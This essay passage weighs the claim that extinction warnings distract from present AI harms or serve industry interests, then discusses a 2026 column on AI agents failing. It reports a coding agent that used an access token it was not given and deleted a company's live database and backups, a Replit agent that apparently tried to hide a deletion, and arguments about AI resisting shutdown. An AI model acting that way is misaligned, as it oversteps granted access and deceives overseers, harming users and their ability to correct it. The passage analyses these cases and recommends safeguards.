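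By then, some German science journalists also no longer thought they had to choose between the two subjects. At a press briefing on 1 December 2023, the moderator said that the public debate had advanced enough for people to discuss superintelligence without obscuring other problems, and that some of those problems, including the market power of a few companies, had got worse (Science Media Center, *Transkript AGI und Alignment*, 2023).

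### Who benefits from the warnings?

The industry-interest claim, that extinction warnings benefit the AI companies whose leaders issue them, is independent of the distraction claim. Warnings could help OpenAI raise money without distracting legislators, or the reverse.

Sascha Lobo, another Spiegel columnist, combines the two. In *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?* (2024), an interview with the novelist Karl von Wendt for a journal of technology assessment, Reinhard Heil says Lobo warns that AI companies have an interest in focusing on speculative future risks to distract from present ones. Readers could easily confuse Lobo's position with Stöcker's because they write for the same magazine, but there is no good evidence that Stöcker has made this claim about the AI industry.

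Extinction warnings may help companies impress investors, because a product that might end civilisation sounds extremely powerful. They can also make executives look responsible and influence which rules governments write. Two weeks before the extinction statement, Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. A licence is a small expense for OpenAI and a large one for a new competitor. Around the same time, as AppleInsider noted, he was objecting to possible "over-regulation" by the European Union. Someone protecting a business might well prefer rules for future systems to rules for products already on sale, but so might someone who honestly believed that the danger grows with a system's abilities.

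Von Wendt grants much of this. He finds it understandable that people distrust Musk and Altman, who may be acting out of commercial calculation or self-importance and who do everything they can to bring about the risks they warn of. But he replies that they are far from the only people giving such warnings. He points out that more than 200 well-known scientists, including Bengio, Hinton and Russell, signed the extinction statement, and that most academics have no AI company to promote. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman backed a similar appeal that autumn. Von Wendt finds it arrogant of Lobo to call such people "useful idiots", and would rather discuss their arguments than their motives.

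It is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the warnings as marketing, but it does not show that the scientists are right. Professors can also gain attention and research money from a frightening subject, and a suspicious reader could question von Wendt's motives too, because he writes thrillers about out-of-control AI. That is a good reason to follow his advice and look at the arguments.

The Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, had no AI product to sell either. Fortune describes it as a non-profit research organisation. The Center says it wants to expand research on AI safety, and AppleInsider mentions a $100,000 workshop it funded in 2022 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. It does benefit when people take the dangers seriously, because donors then have more reason to support it, but that interest differs from OpenAI's.

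The pause letter fits the industry-interest claim even less well. It accused the laboratories of an "out-of-control race" and asked them to stop work on their next products. A pause could still have helped a competitor that was behind, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

### The 2026 column

By 2026 Stöcker was writing directly about the alignment problem. The English version of *Welcome to the Age of Artificial Stupidity* appeared on a blog on 15 May. The German original is probably a week or two older, because Stöcker describes late April events as the previous week's news.

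Stöcker begins with ordinary breakdowns, such as the more than a hundred robotaxis that stopped in the middle of traffic in Wuhan, China. Many passengers apparently did not dare to get out. He writes that digital devices have always failed by not working, but AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, can also fail by doing something they shouldn't.

His main example is the start-up PocketOS, which makes software for car dealers and rental firms. Its head, Jer Crane, was using the programming tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), Crane gave the agent a routine task in a staging environment, a practice area separate from the live system. When the agent ran into a credential that didn't match, it looked for a solution without asking and found an access token in an unrelated file. It then deleted the live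 database and all the backups in nine seconds, with one command to the company's cloud provider. The provider later restored the data.

When Crane confronted the agent, it wrote, "I have violated every principle I was given." This confession is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can write a fitting apology for almost any mistake. Stöcker treats it ironically, as a perfect imitation of a human bungler.

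Stöcker also cites a February report in the Financial Times that an AI programming bot had taken down an Amazon service, which Amazon blamed on "user error, not an AI error". In the summer of 2025, an agent from the software platform Replit deleted a company's database and apparently at first tried to hide the deletion. Many developers blamed Crane as well, for giving an agent too many permissions. Stöcker accepts that one can see it both ways, but he calls these cases the first examples of a problem that theorists predicted more than sixty years ago.

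Whether the PocketOS deletion counts as misalignment depends on the definition. It fits Stöcker's, which covers unacceptable means as well as misunderstood goals. Some researchers use a narrower definition, under which a system is misaligned only if it isn't trying to do what its user wants. Under that definition, the deletion could be plain incompetence, since the agent may have wrongly assumed that the command affected only the practice area. The best evidence that it was more than a mistake is that the agent met an obstacle that should have made it stop, and got past it with a token Crane had not supplied for this task.

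Of the warnings Stöcker cites, Norbert Wiener's about machines too fast to interrupt fits the case best, since nobody could have stepped in within nine seconds. Russell's comparison with King Midas fits less well, because Midas got exactly what he asked for, though not what he wanted, while Crane got neither. Russell also remarked, as von Wendt quotes in his interview, that if people forget to mention something they care about, an AI may push it to an extreme. This fits better than the Midas comparison, since people who give an agent a routine task don't think to tell it to preserve the company's database, just as nobody in Bostrom's paperclip story told the AI to preserve humanity.

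Stöcker also cites Hinton's warnings and expects the problem to grow. Three anecdotes cannot show how often agents go wrong, but his forecast is reasonable. Companies are giving agents more work and more access, so the number of accidents can rise even if each agent becomes more reliable.

The column does not contradict his Dresden talk, where he said that AI does not understand meaning and has no consciousness, because an agent that lacks both can still delete a database if it has access and chooses a bad command.

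### Present harm and loss of control

The distraction claim assumes that present harms and loss of control are separate subjects. They are hard to separate in the PocketOS case, where an agent caused real harm by acting in a way its user had not approved and could not stop in time.

The PocketOS agent was still a long way from the kind of AI that von Wendt fears. He calls an AI uncontrollable if it can thwart or get around every attempt to correct or prevent its decisions. He expects a system with long-term plans to resist being switched off, because it cannot reach its goal once off. In early 2024 he said that models such as GPT-4 did not yet make and pursue such plans. The PocketOS agent got around one obstacle, but there is no sign that it tried to keep running, spread to other computers or stop anyone from restoring the data. Replit's agent came a little closer if it really tried to hide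 its mistake, since people can't correct an error they don't know about.

HIIG's post offers a different reading of such accidents, in which machines "do not simply act", because people deploy them and remain responsible. Stöcker, by contrast, calls the new agents actors. These views are less opposed than they sound. Crane chose the tool, and other people designed a system in which one command could destroy the backups along with the database, but none of them decided to delete anything. Holding people responsible is sensible partly because it gives them a reason to restrict what their agents can do.

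The same precautions help with both concerns. A company can limit each agent to the access its task needs, require human approval before any permanent deletion, and keep backups where the agent can't reach them. These measures would have protected PocketOS and would make it harder for a more capable agent to do serious damage, though a very capable one might get around them. They would not help the Kenyan contractors or someone denied a bank loan because of biased software.
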